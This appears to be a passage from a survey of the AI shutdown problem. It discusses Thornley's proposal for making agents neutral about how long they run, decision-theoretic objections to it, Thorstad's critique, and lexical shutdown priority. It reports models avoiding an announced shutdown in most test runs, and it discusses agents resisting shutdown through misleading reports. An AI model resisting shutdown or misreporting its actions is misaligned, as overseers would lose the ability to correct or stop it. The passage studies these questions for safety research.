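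Thornley's 2023 essay "There are no coherence theorems" makes a more general objection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness as an axiom, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Showing that requires a money-pump argument, which works only if the agent ignores the options it has passed up. Machina made much the same objection to Hammond's argument for independence.

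The objection is right about the theorems, but training on ordinary rewards might still remove the gaps. In the maze experiments, agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality even though nobody had tried to exploit them. It is an open question how well neutrality would survive further training on such rewards.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument for completion in 2023. They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members can all gain by agreeing in advance to each give way on some decisions, and such agreements tend to fill the gaps in the committee's preferences. This argument seems less of a problem for Thornley's agent, which already makes trades of this kind by adding up utilities across lengths. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, where every option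 leaves some chance of each length.

The agent still violates lottery independence. Suppose it has no preference between a short trajectory with 2 paperclips and a long one with 2. Now suppose its choice is subject to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, it gets the trajectory it picked. If the coin lands tails, it gets either a short trajectory with 1 paperclip or a long one with 3, with equal probability.

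| Plan | Average if the trajectory is short | Average if it is long |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the short one | 1.67 | 3 |
| Pick the long one | 1 | 2.33 |

Neutrality requires the agent to prefer the first plan, although both plans mix the same third lottery with options between which the agent has no preference. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a more general conflict. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, independence is incompatible with *negative dominance*. Negative dominance allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Thornley uses negative dominance in his own argument, so his agent can't satisfy independence in full. If the coin lets the agent pick, the agent chooses at random again and may abandon its plan. Such an agent therefore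 needs to be trained to keep to its plans as well as to be neutral.

### Requests to shut down and the cost of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts most of Thornley's axioms for the sake of argument but points out that nobody in Thornley's decision tree has asked the agent to shut down. A request can change what an agent does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request also carries information. If it convinces the research agent that continuing has a 5 per cent chance of doing damage as bad as losing 100 facts, the value of continuing falls from 5 to −0.25, and the agent prefers to shut down. Once asked, an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to be indifferent to an attempt to shut it down, since interfering would mean defying someone.

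Thornley intends POST to protect against agents with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do everything people want and still care about them enough to heed an urgent warning. He also thinks the experimental evidence is weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

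These results suggest that confusion about instructions explains much of the resistance in those models. They provide little evidence about an agent that understands the request and has a strong reason to refuse, the case POST is meant for. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorems don't show how likely such an agent is, but a safeguard against an unlikely disaster can be worth having if its drawbacks are small.

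Thorstad argues that this requirement sacrifices a lot of value. In a maze where the long route offers a thousand times as many coins, a POST agent takes the short route half the time. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares the agent only with the best it could do at the length it chose. In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, a small Llama model scored a perfect 1 for usefulness even though it took the less valuable coin in 564 of 1,000 cases.

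Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not she goes to jail, she will be richer if she doesn't pay her taxes. Thornley answers a similar comparison by saying that such reasoning fails because the person prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, while a POST agent has no corresponding preference between running for different lengths of time. This defends the agent's consistency but doesn't help a principal who cares how long it runs. Suppose a job will take two days and the agent's server rental ends tonight. A neutral agent won't pay to renew the rental just to finish the job. Developers could reward it for renewing rentals, but each such exception teaches it to value a way of staying switched on.

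### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an agent that has to learn what a person wants. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will stay under her supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about her preferences. Her preferences may also be incomplete. If she has to choose between two answers that she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days. The agent will then mistake her lack of a preference for an error, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

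One proposal gives shutdown *lexical* priority. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only when choosing between options that comply equally. No reward for the task can then outweigh an instruction to shut down, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh a penalty for disobedience added to the agent's other goals.

A rule that gives obedience absolute priority over finishing the task violates continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the best option is to obey and finish the task, the middle one is to obey and leave it unfinished, and the worst is to disobey and finish it. Any mixture of the best and worst with even a one in a billion chance of disobeying is worse than the middle option, so no mixture is exactly as good as the middle option. Taken literally, the rule would make an agent abandon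 useful work to remove a negligible risk of disobedience, so in practice it would need a threshold below which risks don't count.

Lexical priority makes an agent's aversion to resisting shutdown as strong as possible, but it doesn't ensure that the agent recognizes every form of resistance, such as a misleading report. POST avoids this problem because developers can easily measure how long a trajectory lasts, but it gives no protection when the agent can resist without sacrificing anything. The two approaches can therefore support each other. As Thornley points out, even a weak and patchy aversion means that resisting involves some sacrifice, which a neutral agent won't make.
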